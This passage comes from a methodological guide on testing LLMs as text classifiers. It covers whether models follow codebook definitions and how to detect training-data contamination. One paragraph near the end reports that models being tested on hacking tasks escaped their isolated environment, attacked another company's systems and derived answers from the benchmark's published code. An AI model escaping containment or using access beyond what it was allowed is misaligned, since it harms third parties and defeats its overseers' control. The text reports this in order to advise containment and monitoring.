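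Mishra and colleagues' audit of political violence probably has a similar flaw. They kept the text of each entry unchanged, but entries in the BFRS codebook mention label names. For example, the entry for assassination explains that the murder of an imam is an ASSASSINATION because the killers seem to have singled him out. If that entry's heading were changed to "riot", the explanation would contradict it.

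### Tests that need no gold labels

Several checks are possible before anyone has labelled a single text. Halterman and Keith, whose study has since appeared in the journal *Political Analysis*, propose four:

- **Valid labels.** Does the model answer only with labels from the codebook?
- **Recovering definitions.** If the prompt asks about a definition copied word for word from the codebook, does the model return its label?
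- **Recovering examples.** Does it correctly label the examples printed in the codebook?
- **Order.** Do its answers stay the same when the entries appear in reverse or random order?

Halterman and Keith ran these tests on BFRS with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Three models did well on the first three tests, and Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, from later stages. All four were sensitive to order. The first three tests are easy because the model only has to match a passage with an identical one in the prompt. Failing them is a good reason to reject a model, but passing them is weak evidence of how it will handle a new text.

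Three further tests require gold labels. One gives the categories neutral names, and another swaps their names. In the third, Halterman and Keith add a note to the codebook that a category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant, and add a sentence about elephants to the document. They try all four combinations of altered and unaltered codebook and document. The label should change only when both are altered. Since elephants have nothing to do with the ordinary meaning of a label such as "riot", the model can pass only by using the written rule. Mistral-7B and Llama-8B did poorly.

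Mistral-7B made similar mistakes with real rules. The manifesto codebook excludes education from its welfare category, but the model assigned that category to a promise of more money for students. It also labelled an event a rally when the article used the word "rally" but the event better fitted the definition of a demonstration. The strongest evidence is that Mistral-7B's score rose when the definitions were removed from a version of the BFRS codebook that contained only names and definitions.

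### Odd instructions, small models and memory

If a codebook labels the definition of terrorism "riot", the label looks like a misprint, and a human coder would ask about it. A model that uses the ordinary meaning of "riot" may be making a reasonable guess about what the researcher wants, but the reassignment audit counts that guess as a failure.

In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They defined "contradiction" to mean that the second sentence must be true if the first is. GPT-4 noticed that this definition conflicted with the label and declined to answer, while three smaller models answered anyway. Declining is arguably the best response to a faulty codebook because it alerts the researcher to the error.

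When Mohammadi and colleagues swapped the definitions between labels, GPT-4 still answered, but its correlation with the gold labels fell from 0.83 to an average of 0.74. The correlation would have fallen much further if GPT-4 had consistently followed the swapped definitions, so it seems to have mostly kept the labels' ordinary meanings.

Neutral names avoid the conflict between a label's supplied definition and its familiar meaning, because a code such as L001 has no ordinary meaning. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) used such codes with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. Replacing label names with codes changed the scores little on a codebook for classifying politicians' statements about European summits, for example as claiming credit or shifting blame. On BFRS, the catch-all category did better with its usual name, "other", than with a code.

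Neutral label names test whether the model can classify from the definitions alone. Reassigning familiar names also tests whether it follows a definition that conflicts with a word's usual meaning. Most real codebooks, including the train team's, fall between these cases. The team's written definition of a complaint, for example, narrows the ordinary meaning but doesn't replace it with an unrelated one.

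Labelled examples can lead a model to use label names with their reassigned meanings. When Mishra and colleagues added similar texts whose labels matched the reassigned definitions, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 against the new mapping rose from about 0.02 to between 0.49 and 0.70. The model could therefore use the names in unfamiliar ways, but it may have done so by copying the labels of the most similar examples, without making any more use of the definitions.

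Another objection is that the models are small and old. Mishra and colleagues also ran a shorter version of the audit, with 200 texts and one rearrangement, on Llama-3.3-70B. It followed the definition for 24.5% of protest events, 24.5% of reports of political violence and none of the manifesto sentences, and the original mapping for 57%, 45% and 49.5%, respectively. Larger size alone evidently doesn't solve the problem, but Llama-3.3-70B is also far behind the best models of late 2026.

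Training can improve a model's adherence to supplied definitions. *Definition-Guided In-Context Learning for Zero-Shot Spoken Language Understanding* (2026) permuted definitions in tasks that classify speech. An ordinary pretrained model kept 17% of its macro-F1, an instruction-tuned version kept 21%, and a version trained specifically to use supplied definitions kept 68%.

A model that had memorised BFRS would still give the original labels after the definitions were reassigned, but so would a model that had only learned the usual meaning of "terrorism" from other text. Failure to follow the new definitions is therefore not evidence of memorisation. The ordinary meaning is the likelier explanation here, because BFRS was not online when Halterman and Keith obtained it from its creators. The manifestos and their codebook were online, and probably in the training data, yet the models Halterman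 and Keith tested scored worst on that dataset, with a weighted F1 of 0.21 at best.

### Recent models and genuine rival definitions

A more natural test uses definitions that researchers disagree about. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B, label the same texts under each of 25 published definitions of six concepts. The models could answer *include*, *exclude* or *indeterminate*, the last for texts that omit a fact the definition requires.

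Definition sensitivity is the share of texts whose label changes when one definition replaces a rival, averaged over all pairs of definitions. Some labels would change with any new wording, so Mamaev and colleagues also reworded definitions without altering their rules. They call the share of labels that changed then the paraphrase floor. The table gives sensitivity first and the floor second:

| Concept | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen 3.6 27B | Claude Sonnet 5 |
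|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 39.5% / 5.6% | 44.1% / 8.7% | 47.1% / 12.0% |
| Terrorism | 41.1% / 13.8% | 22.1% / 10.9% | 38.8% / 13.9% |
| Hate speech | 3.4% / 1.6% | 5.0% / 2.2% | 2.9% / 1.4% |

Sensitivity exceeded the floor for every model and concept, including the three not shown. The models labeled at most 3.3% of the texts as hate speech under any definition, which left little room for labels to differ between definitions, so the low figures for hate speech don't mean that the models ignored the definitions.

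The direction of the changes is even stronger evidence that the model applied the supplied definitions. The Crowd Counting Consortium narrowed its definition of protest in 2024, partly by excluding strikes and workers' pickets. When Mamaev and colleagues replaced the 2021 definition with the 2024 one, Claude Sonnet 5 changed 309 labels from *include* to *exclude* and only 14 from *exclude* to *include*. Random instability would have produced a more even split.

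One text in Mamaev and colleagues' study is almost exactly the case in the thought experiment. In it, gunmen shot and killed a senior army general outside his home, and a militant group claimed responsibility. All three models called this terrorism under a definition that doesn't distinguish soldiers from civilians. Under a definition that says the main victims are generally civilians, all three excluded it and cited the general's military role. The researchers chose this text as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often the models get such cases right.

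The experiment had no gold labels, so it shows that the definitions affected the answers but not whether the answers were correct. One comparison gives an idea of the error rate. Mamaev and colleagues tightened a definition of assassination by requiring that the attack succeed. Any text that meets the stricter definition must also meet the looser one, but of the texts a model included under the stricter definition, it excluded 4.5% to 9.6% under the looser one.

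The sensitivity figures for protest and terrorism are also higher than they would be for a random sample of news, because Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline cases. Some of Claude Sonnet 5's label changes are noise, since 8.2% of its labels changed even when the researchers repeated the same prompts on 182 items.

Even so, the general conclusion that models neglect definitions doesn't hold for these three models. Whether they would pass the reassignment audit is unknown, since neither Mishra and colleagues nor He and colleagues tested a frontier model. Recent models can still make errors when a label name is vague, as GPT-5 and three others probably did with "needs context" in Kanganis and Keith's test.

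### Familiar concepts and confident mistakes

If the everyday meaning influences the labels, models whose own concept is close to the codebook's should do better. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, tested this with nine models and six datasets of toxic or hateful posts, each with its own definition. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic and measured how similar the explanation was to the dataset's definition.

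After they removed differences between datasets, similarity correlated with accuracy at 0.41 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.62). They also gave each model the first 40% of a post and measured how well it reproduced the rest. Three versions of this memorisation measure correlated slightly negatively with accuracy (−0.15 to −0.19), which fits the earlier finding that exposure to unlabelled texts hardly affects classification. The correlation with conceptual similarity doesn't prove causation, because a generally better model may both explain toxicity in a more standard way and classify posts more accurately.

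Casanova and colleagues also measured how often more detailed prompts correct a model's initial errors. They began with prompts that contained only the task name, then added definitions, examples or both. The additions corrected 34.8% of the original errors, but just 20.8% of those where the model had reported more than 90% confidence. Supplying the dataset's own definition raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%.

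These figures may overstate how often the models wrongly kept their answers, because every gold label is counted as correct. Coders often disagree about toxicity, and if a coder departed from the dataset's definition, a model that kept its answer may have been right.

Giving the models a definition from the wrong dataset changed their answers. The share of posts they labeled toxic was 7 to 12 percentage points too low with narrow definitions, which require an attack on a group, and 9 to 13 points too high with broad ones. But neither confidence nor accuracy was a reliable sign of the mistake. Average confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, and accuracy was 82.6% with one of the wrong definitions, compared with 82.0% with the right ones.

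### When the codebook or the gold labels are at fault

A model can apply the supplied definition and still assign a wrong label if the written definition is incomplete. With the codebook on European summits mentioned above, the original coders reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Tai and Li cite a later study in which independent coders working from the published codebook reached about 0.43. The training sessions evidently covered parts of the scheme that the codebook left out, and these were unavailable to any model.

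BFRS's definition of assassination requires an attempt to kill a specific person, but a clarification extends the label to any body found with bullet wounds. A model that labels such a body an assassination when the death is unexplained follows the clarification but contradicts the definition. Tai and Li also found that coders had given different gold labels to near-identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses.

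They recommend reading five to ten errors of each common type and deciding whether the fault lies with the model, the codebook or the gold labels. Only a fault in the codebook justifies rewriting it. For BFRS, they rewrote the entries for *assassination* and for *other*, which had been little more than a list of exclusions. On held-out texts, the changes raised Llama-3.3-70B's F1 for *other* from 0.43 to 0.54 and Gemma 4 31B's by about 0.05. These gains show that both models responded to the new wording, but not that the new rules capture the concept better.

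### Testing the train team's definition of a complaint

The train team can look for its own equivalent of the attacks on soldiers. Before seeing the model's answers, the coders mark every post whose everyday label differs from its gold label. Suppose they find 120, all of them grumbles that most people would call complaints but that the codebook makes reports. The team then runs the model with three versions of the prompt:

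| Prompt | Correct on the 120 | Correct on the other 880 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label names only | 15 | 765 | 78% |
| Names and definitions | 60 | 760 | 82% |
| Neutral codes and definitions | 90 | 750 | 84% |

Supplying the definitions corrects the model's labels for 45 of the disputed posts. Replacing the word "complaint" with a code corrects another 30, so the word was probably leading the model to depart from the written rule. With the original prompt, the model labels only half of the disputed posts correctly, plus or minus about 9 percentage points.

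The team should also reword the definitions without changing the rules, and reverse their order. If that changes as many labels as removing the word "complaint" does, the difference between the last two rows may only reflect the model's sensitivity to prompt changes. If it changes far fewer labels, the team could give the category a less familiar name, such as *demand for redress*, and test that name on new posts.

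The 82% fairly measures how often the model agrees with the coders on posts like these. It would be misleading as evidence that the model applies the team's definition of a complaint, because the model does so only about half the time when that definition affects the label.

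## Testing whether a model has seen a dataset

The train team can use dates to argue that its model has not seen the posts, because the model's training data ends in June and the posts are from October. A team that uses older texts, or tests a newer model after publishing its file, has to look for signs of exposure in the training data or in the model's behaviour. Most available tests detect exposure to a text, but in classification, exposure to the label usually matters more.

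### A known text and an unknown label

If a later model is given the first half of a post from the dataset and writes the second half word for word, the post was probably in its training data, but the gold label may not have been. Asking the model for the label doesn't show whether it saw the label in training, because it could have remembered a correct answer, such as *complaint*, or worked it out from the post.

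Li and Flanigan tested whether models had seen Spider, a dataset in which a model turns a question into a database query. Their prompts left out the names of the tables and columns, so a model that reproduced the original query exactly, names included, had very probably seen it. They rule out tests of this kind for classification. A label in the train dataset, for example, is one of four words, so a match shows very little.

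Mistakes in the gold labels can help show whether a model has seen a dataset. If a spreadsheet error labeled 20 posts *request* when they plainly request nothing, a model that classifies the posts from their text should give most of them a different label. A model that reproduces 15 of the wrong labels has probably seen the file. A careful team makes few such mistakes, though, so there will rarely be many to check.

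### Searching the training data

If the developer has published the training data, the team can search it for the posts. This is the only common test that can directly show that the model was trained on posts together with their labels.

Anyone searching the training data for a dataset has to decide how much overlap counts as contamination. According to *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (Shi, Ajith and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3's developers counted an item as contaminated if it shared any run of 13 words with the training data. Others have required 70% of an item's eight-word runs to appear in the training data. Many train posts are shorter than 13 words, so the 13-word rule would miss them even if the training data contained exact copies.

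Li and Flanigan looked for examples of whole tasks in the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two chat models built on Meta's LLaMA. They wrote a search pattern for each task and read the matches by hand. Four of their 16 datasets had no distinctive pattern to search for. For the other 12, they found examples in six of the 24 combinations of model and dataset, with at most 33 examples in any one.

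Both models outscored LLaMA by 7 to 15 points on every task with more than one example in the data. But the largest gain, 24 points for Alpaca on CREPE, came on a task with none, so fine-tuning in general may explain much of the improvement.

Failing to find a dataset in a model's training data is weaker evidence than finding it. The data may contain the dataset in another file format or with different spacing, and the soft-contamination study found that searches for shared strings miss reworded copies. *Data Contamination Quiz* (2023) also calls it impractical to check every test item against pretraining data because the data is so large.

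For a closed model, searching the web is a rough substitute for searching the training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word sequences appeared in the top five results and the results also contained the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. A flag shows that the answer is online, but not that any developer trained on it. They also estimated that contamination added 4 points to accuracy, but they calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the share flagged and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it isn't a measurement.

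### Asking the model to complete an item

A completion test needs only the ability to send prompts, so it works on closed models. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, call their version guided instruction:

1. Draw ten items at random from one part of a dataset, such as the test set.
2. Give the model the name of the dataset and the part, the beginning of an item and its gold label. Ask it to finish the item exactly as it appears in the dataset.
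3. Have GPT-4 compare each completion with the original, using a few examples that people have judged.
4. Flag the whole part if at least one completion matches exactly or at least two nearly match.

The method was tested on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using 14 parts of seven datasets. Its results matched the judgments of two human experts on all 14 parts for GPT-4 and on 13 for GPT-3.5, a reported accuracy of 92% to 100%.

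That figure measures how closely GPT-4's judgments match the experts', not how well the method detects exposure, because the experts judged the same completions and nobody outside OpenAI knew what the training data contained. For GPT-3.5, the experts saw signs of contamination in only one part, and the method missed it. A rule that never flags anything would also have scored 13 out of 14.

Golchin and Surdeanu's experiment with planted data is better evidence. They trained GPT-3.5 further on items from three datasets that had shown no signs of exposure, and their method then found at least one exact match in each. The method can therefore detect deliberate, recent exposure, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would detect a single copy in pretraining data.

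They also compared these prompts with ones that left out the dataset's name. On the test set of AG News, a collection of news items sorted by topic, naming the dataset raised the overlap between GPT-4's completions and the originals from 0.16 to 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that GPT-4 had seen the texts as part of the dataset and not only on news sites. That makes pair exposure more likely but doesn't establish it, because the prompt supplied the label, so the model never had to recall it.

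A model can fail to complete an item it has seen. GPT-4o reproduced only 3.4% of the descriptions of bills in Congress, although it had probably seen many more. At that rate, a sample of ten items would contain no exact match 70% of the time, so a team with 1,000 posts should test them all. Filters that stop a model from reproducing copyrighted text can also block its answer. Golchin and Surdeanu think this is why an older method, which asks for the first items of a dataset, gave no clear result for GPT-4 in any of 14 cases.

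A completion test can wrongly suggest that a model has seen a short text. Given "Forty minutes on a freezing platform again", a model might well guess the continuation "I hate this line" without having seen the post. A post that ends with a ticket number would be a much better test, because a model is unlikely to guess the number.

### Asking the model to recognise an item

Recognizing a text is usually easier than recalling it. In the *Data Contamination Quiz*, the model has to pick the original item from a set that also includes reworded versions. With four options, a model that guesses at random will be right 25% of the time. Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025) note in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data* that this format is easier to score and may avoid copyright filters.

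A score above 25% isn't enough to show exposure. The model may favour the first option, or pick the one version that reads like a hurried passenger's writing rather than a language model's. The team therefore needs to give the model the same kind of quiz on posts it can't have seen, and compare the two scores. A low score is also hard to interpret because, according to the *Data Contamination Quiz*, developers have updated their models in ways that make them resistant to earlier tests.

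Ronval and colleagues used a similar test on nine tables. They showed each model 50 original rows and 50 rows with one value swapped for another from the same column, and asked whether each row was original. The open models scored about 50% or less, GPT-4o 60% and Gemini 1.5 70%. A swapped value can make a row implausible, for example by giving a young child an occupation, so a capable model could beat chance without having memorised anything.

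Their other tests, such as asking for a dataset's column names, included a thyroid cancer table as a control. It was released long after every model's training cutoff, and no model showed any sign of having seen it. Many models could list the column names of older tables but couldn't complete a row. For a text dataset, the equivalent would be a model that can describe the codebook but has not memorised the posts.

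Reddy and Karmakar hid part of each of their 513 questions, either a wrong answer option or a single word, and asked six models to restore it. The test flagged 72.5% of the questions on average, five times as many as their web search did. They call this strong evidence of memorisation because a word picked at random would almost never be right. But a reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence, and Reddy and Karmakar didn't compare these results with results on questions the models couldn't have seen.

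DeepSeek-R1's results also look like a fault in the scoring. The model restored none of the hidden words and answered only 29% of a separate sample of MMLU questions correctly, when guessing would give 25%. Reddy and Karmakar interpret this as a distinctive form of memorisation, but a simpler explanation would be that the scoring program misread the model's answers.

### Asking for examples of the task

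Li and Flanigan looked for task contamination by asking 12 models to write training examples for each of their 16 datasets. The examples didn't have to match real ones. The earliest instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 produced examples for three datasets, its successor for seven, and GPT-3.5-turbo for 13. Vicuna did so for four and Alpaca for none. The six models without instruction tuning couldn't follow the request, so the test can't show whether they were contaminated.

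Li and Flanigan interpret the rise from 3 to 13 as growing contamination. The later models were also better at following instructions, which would produce the same rise. Any leading model of 2026 could write a plausible *complaint* or *request* about a train after reading the codebook, so a positive result would now be very weak evidence of contamination.

The test also misses known cases. It flagged only two of the six combinations in which the search of Alpaca's and Vicuna's data had found examples. The models date from 2023, and six cases are too few for a reliable detection rate, but the misses show that a model can test negative despite exposure.

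### Measuring how familiar a text is

A model usually gives a higher probability to text it has trained on. Shi and colleagues built a test called Min-K% Prob on the least likely words, the same kind of signal that the spiking method uses. The procedure is:

1. Run the text through the model and record the probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the *K*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues used 20%.
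3. Average the logarithms of those probabilities.
4. Flag the text as seen if the average is above a chosen threshold.

If *M* is the set of tokens kept and |*M*| is their number, the score of a text *x* is

$$\text{Min-}K\%(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x_i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Suppose a post has 15 tokens, and the three least likely have probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05. The score is −3.8. If training on the post had raised these probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the score would be −1.2.

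The direction of the threshold is easy to get wrong. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Min-K% Prob to confirm that its new data was largely absent from the models' pretraining data. But the paper states the rule backwards, with a high score indicating that the text is *unseen*. If the code followed the printed rule, the result would instead suggest that the models had seen much of the data.

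Min-K% Prob needs the probabilities of the post's own tokens, which many closed models don't provide. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a refinement called Min-K%++ needs the probabilities of every possible next token. The same paper notes that Min-K% Prob tends to flag unseen texts made up of common words. For example, it would probably flag "The train is late again" even if the model had never seen it.

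### How well likelihood tests work

Researchers usually report the AUC of these tests, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfectly separating seen from unseen texts. Shi and colleagues compared 394 Wikipedia pages about old events with 394 about events from 2023, which the models couldn't have seen. The Min-K% Prob test had an average AUC of 0.72 across five models.

Researchers trained LLaMA 7B on text that included 200 items from each of four datasets, and held back 200 others from each. The average AUC for telling the included items from the held-back ones was 0.86. It was 0.98 for IMDB, a classification dataset of long film reviews. When they cut the learning rate to a tenth, the AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.76 for IMDB and from 0.91 to 0.64 for BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

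The Wikipedia comparison is seriously flawed because the seen and unseen pages also differ in date. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) removed that difference in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* They used Pythia, a family of open models with published training data, and took unseen texts from the part of the same collection that the developers had held out of training.

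Five tests, including Min-K% Prob, were close to chance on models of up to 12 billion parameters. No test scored above 0.6 except on computer code. On Wikipedia, Min-K% Prob scored 0.52 for the largest model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the unseen pages with newer ones, its score rose to 0.72, the same as the average Shi and colleagues had found. The test had apparently responded to new names and topics. Duan and colleagues caution that they couldn't reproduce the earlier set-up exactly, so date may not explain the whole difference.

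A date difference is easy to detect without a language model. *SoK* (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts to separate the "seen" from the "unseen" texts in six datasets used to evaluate such tests, and found strong differences in all six. *Gap-K%* (2026), which introduces a newer test, still has this problem in one of its two benchmarks, the dated Wikipedia pages. The other benchmark is the collection that Duan and colleagues built.

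Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the poor results. Developers train a model on most texts only about once, among a vast number of others, so each text has little effect on the model. Unseen texts also share many phrases with seen ones. On average, 39% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia pages from the same period appeared somewhere in the training data, compared with 14% for the newer pages.

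Small edits cause the opposite problem. Replacing one random token in each seen text made the tests classify nearly all of them as unseen. Replacing usernames with "@user" before running a test could hide real exposure in the same way. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) calls exact membership a "blurred target" for both reasons.

Tests that use more compute do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) compared the target model with reference models, and this method easily beat chance on pretrained models. Few outside teams would have the resources to run it. The study also found no correlation between whether a text could be extracted from a model and whether the test detected it, so a failed completion test doesn't predict what a likelihood test would find.

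### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) tests for exposure to a whole file. If the items in a dataset are in random order, a model that has never seen the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher probability than other orders, but a model trained on the file may.

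The basic test computes the log probability of the whole dataset in its published order, *X*, and in *m* shuffled orders, *X*₁ to *X*ₘ. The *p*-value is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles with } \log p(X_j) > \log p(X)}{m+1}$$

If the model gives 2 of 99 shuffles a higher likelihood than the published order, *p* is 3/100, or 0.03. If the model has not seen the file, a *p* this low or lower occurs 3% of the time. The other tests don't have this guarantee.

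With 99 shuffles, *p* can't be lower than 0.01. A more sensitive version divides the dataset into blocks, such as 50 blocks of 20 posts. For each block, it subtracts the average log probability of the shuffled orders from the log probability of the published order. A *t*-test then checks whether the average difference is above zero. Both versions need log probabilities for long stretches of text supplied to the model.

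To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a model of 1.4 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets:

| Copies of the test set | Test sets | Items in each | *p*-values (block version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 500 to 1,000 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| 10 | 3 | 1,000 | Below 0.000000001 |
| 50 or 100 | 4 | 544 to 1,533 | Below 0.000000001 |

In further runs, the test began to detect some datasets when the training data contained two copies, and became reasonably dependable at around four. On open models from 2023 and earlier, nearly all the results were statistically insignificant. The main exception was Mistral 7B on ARC, a set of science questions, with a *p*-value of 0.001, which is only borderline given the number of tests run.

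The guarantee fails if the published order isn't random. The test flagged 14 of MMLU's 57 files on models that couldn't have seen them. If the train team published its posts by date, posts about the same breakdown would appear together. A model that had never seen the file could then assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one.

The test cannot detect exposure to a dataset that nobody has published in a fixed order. Even if the model's training data included all 1,000 posts from the web, they appeared in other places and other orders, so the order in the team's private spreadsheet is as arbitrary as any shuffle, and *p* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a published file, a positive result is unusually informative about classification because it is evidence that the model was trained on the file itself. If the file contained the labels, the model was probably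 trained on them too.

### Reasoning models and hidden contamination

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, found that reinforcement learning can hide earlier contamination. They fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters on half the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, with worked answers from a stronger model, and then tried ten detection methods.

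Before reinforcement learning, a test based on the likelihood of the model's answers had an AUC of 0.75. This fell to 0.61 after a short period of training on other questions and approached 0.5 with more training. The AUC of a method that uses a reference model fell from 0.89 to 0.80. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a standard step that limits how far a single update can move the model. When they removed clipping, the likelihood test lost only about 2 points.

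Much of the inflation remained after reinforcement learning. The contaminated model scored 8.8 points higher than an uncontaminated one before this training, and 5.0 points higher when both models had received it. Wang and colleagues give the later figure as 7.1 points, but they compare the contaminated model with an uncontaminated one that had no reinforcement learning.

Fine-tuning finished reasoning models on the benchmarks was also hard to detect. One model's average accuracy rose from 48% to 60%, yet nearly all the detection methods performed close to chance. The fine-tuning had also made the model more confident about similar questions it hadn't seen, so seen and unseen questions looked alike. Nobody has repeated these experiments with text classification. A one-word label would probably give a likelihood test even less information than a page of reasoning does.

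### When most of the items are clean

Even a test that beats chance can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a model has seen 50 of the 1,000 train posts. A test catches 20% of the exposed posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It flags 10 exposed posts and about 48 clean ones, so only about 17% of its alarms are right. If *π* is the share of posts exposed, *s* the share of exposed posts that the test catches and *f* the share of clean posts that it wrongly flags, then

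$$\text{share of alarms that are right} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

These are realistic figures. A test with an AUC of 0.72 would catch about 20% of exposed posts at a false-alarm rate of 5%, provided that the scores of seen and unseen posts follow normal curves of equal width. The same assumption gives figures for the other results:

| AUC | Where a test reached it | Exposed posts caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Alarms that are right |
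|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | Pages from the same period (Duan and colleagues) | 3 | 48 | 6% |
| 0.72 | Old and new pages (Shi and colleagues) | 10 | 48 | 17% |
| 0.86 | Planted benchmark items (Shi and colleagues) | 23 | 48 | 32% |

Removing the flagged posts would hardly help. In the middle row, the team would discard 48 clean posts and keep 40 of the 50 exposed ones, so the exposed share would fall only from 5% to 4.2%. Hou and colleagues make the same point about methods that suppress memorised answers. If a method must first estimate which items leaked, scores stay inflated on the items it misses, and performance suffers on those it wrongly flags.

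Counting alarms across the whole dataset works better, but only for large leaks. With no exposure, the team would expect 50 alarms, give or take about 14. It would expect 58 with 50 exposed posts, well within that range, and 200 if the whole file had leaked. The comparison requires knowing the false-alarm rate for posts of this kind. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) notes that such tests need examples the model is known to have seen, examples it is known not to have seen, and separate data for setting the threshold.

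### A small dataset and a closed model

If the train team can only send prompts, it can't search the training data and probably can't run Min-K% Prob or the order test. It can still search the web for the posts and labels, run the completion test, and give the model the quiz. All three are practical to run on every post.

The quiz is most useful when it compares posts in the published file with similar posts that were left out. Suppose the team collected 1,200 posts in October, published a file of 1,000 chosen at random and withheld the other 200. All 1,200 were public on the web, so a later model may have been trained on any of them. If the model picks the original for 40% of the posts in the file and 25% of the withheld ones, the gap is 15 points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. That would be good evidence that the model was exposed to the file, and so probably to the labels.

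Finding no gap would be much less informative. Suppose the team thinks there is a 10% chance that the model trained on its file, and its test would detect such training 20% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. After a negative result, the chance is still 8.6%. A test that detected 90% of such leaks would lower it to 1.2%, but no study has measured a detection rate for a labelled text dataset in a current closed model. A report of "no contamination detected" is therefore weak evidence unless the team also reports what its test could have detected. Even a very sensitive test for the posts would not show whether the model had trained on somebody else's labelled complaints.

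## Building a dataset so that exposure is limited and visible

The train team can get better evidence than a detection test provides by planning for exposure before it collects anything.

### Before labelling

The most dependable date is the day a developer publishes a model's weights for download. If the team downloads a model in September 2026, that copy can't have been trained on posts written in October, even if the developer misstated the training cutoff or added newer material in post-training. Zhao and colleagues followed this rule when they updated old datasets using only news published after the latest open model's release.

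Collecting posts written after the model's training cutoff prevents the model from having trained on the texts, their labels or any later outcome, but it doesn't prevent task contamination. New posts can also repeat old material, such as an operator's standard apology or a joke from last winter. The team can search the web for a distinctive phrase from each post and drop posts whose phrase appears in earlier text, which is tedious but feasible for 1,000 posts.

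The main drawback is that the protection is temporary. The October posts are new to models released before October, but testing next year's model will require another labelled batch. The rule also gives less assurance for closed models, since a provider can change the weights without changing the model's name, and it doesn't help a researcher who studies posts from 2015.

Documents that were never public can be old and still be unlikely to appear in training data. The train operator might share letters that passengers sent it over the past ten years, which no crawler could have collected. Later models would not see them either unless someone published them, although someone may have quoted a letter in a newspaper or pasted it into a chatbot. The team would need permission to use the letters, would have to remove personal details, and might be unable to let others check the labels.

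Writing private items from scratch is usually more expensive. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a cost of over $120,000 for GPQA, a set of 448 expert-written multiple-choice questions.

The team should also record where each text came from, when its author published it, when the team collected it, and whether the source contains the answer. These records let a later reader work out which models could have been exposed to which texts or answers, though they don't prevent exposure. They take little effort to keep during collection and are hard to reconstruct afterwards. In the audit by Angulo and colleagues, none of 38 documents fully reported whether a test's source material was already public, and only 11% mentioned the issue.

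### During testing

The simplest way to stop a model from looking up answers is to send each post in a separate request, with web search, file access and other tools switched off. The resulting score applies only to use without those tools, since a model that could search might find out who a person named in a post is and label more posts correctly.

Telling the model in the prompt not to search is not enough. Angulo and colleagues exclude such instructions from their list of controls because they work only if the model follows them. If an agent needs tools to do the task, the team should remove the gold labels from its environment, block network access, and read the record of what the agent did.

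Even this can fail with a capable agent. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolated environment and attacked another company's systems. The benchmark's published code had already allowed them to work out how to generate the correct answer to any task. Angulo and colleagues point out that they could do this without any isolation boundary failing. It is unknown whether this affected any reported score. Teams that test agents should therefore keep both labels and scoring code out of the agents' reach, and monitor network traffic from outside the agents' environment.

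Using a service can also expose the dataset to later models, because the provider may train on what users send. The team should choose an interface whose terms exclude this, which may mean an API rather than a chat website, and save a copy of the terms on the day of the test. Its coders should also use only such interfaces when they experiment with models. Outsiders can't check that a provider keeps to its terms. Running a downloaded model on the team's own computer avoids relying on those terms, but it requires suitable hardware and the model might be weaker.

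The team already keeps its trial posts out of the test, which means labelling perhaps 100 extra posts. It also needs to remove near-copies, such as two posts by the same passenger about the same delay.

It also helps to test at least one model whose training data anyone can search. Hou and colleagues included Pythia in their experiments partly for this reason. The train team could search that data for its posts and for older sets of labelled complaints. If the search found neither and the model still scored 80%, exposure would not be needed to explain a closed model's 82%. A score of 65% would be harder to interpret, because the closed model might have been exposed to the data or might be better at the task.

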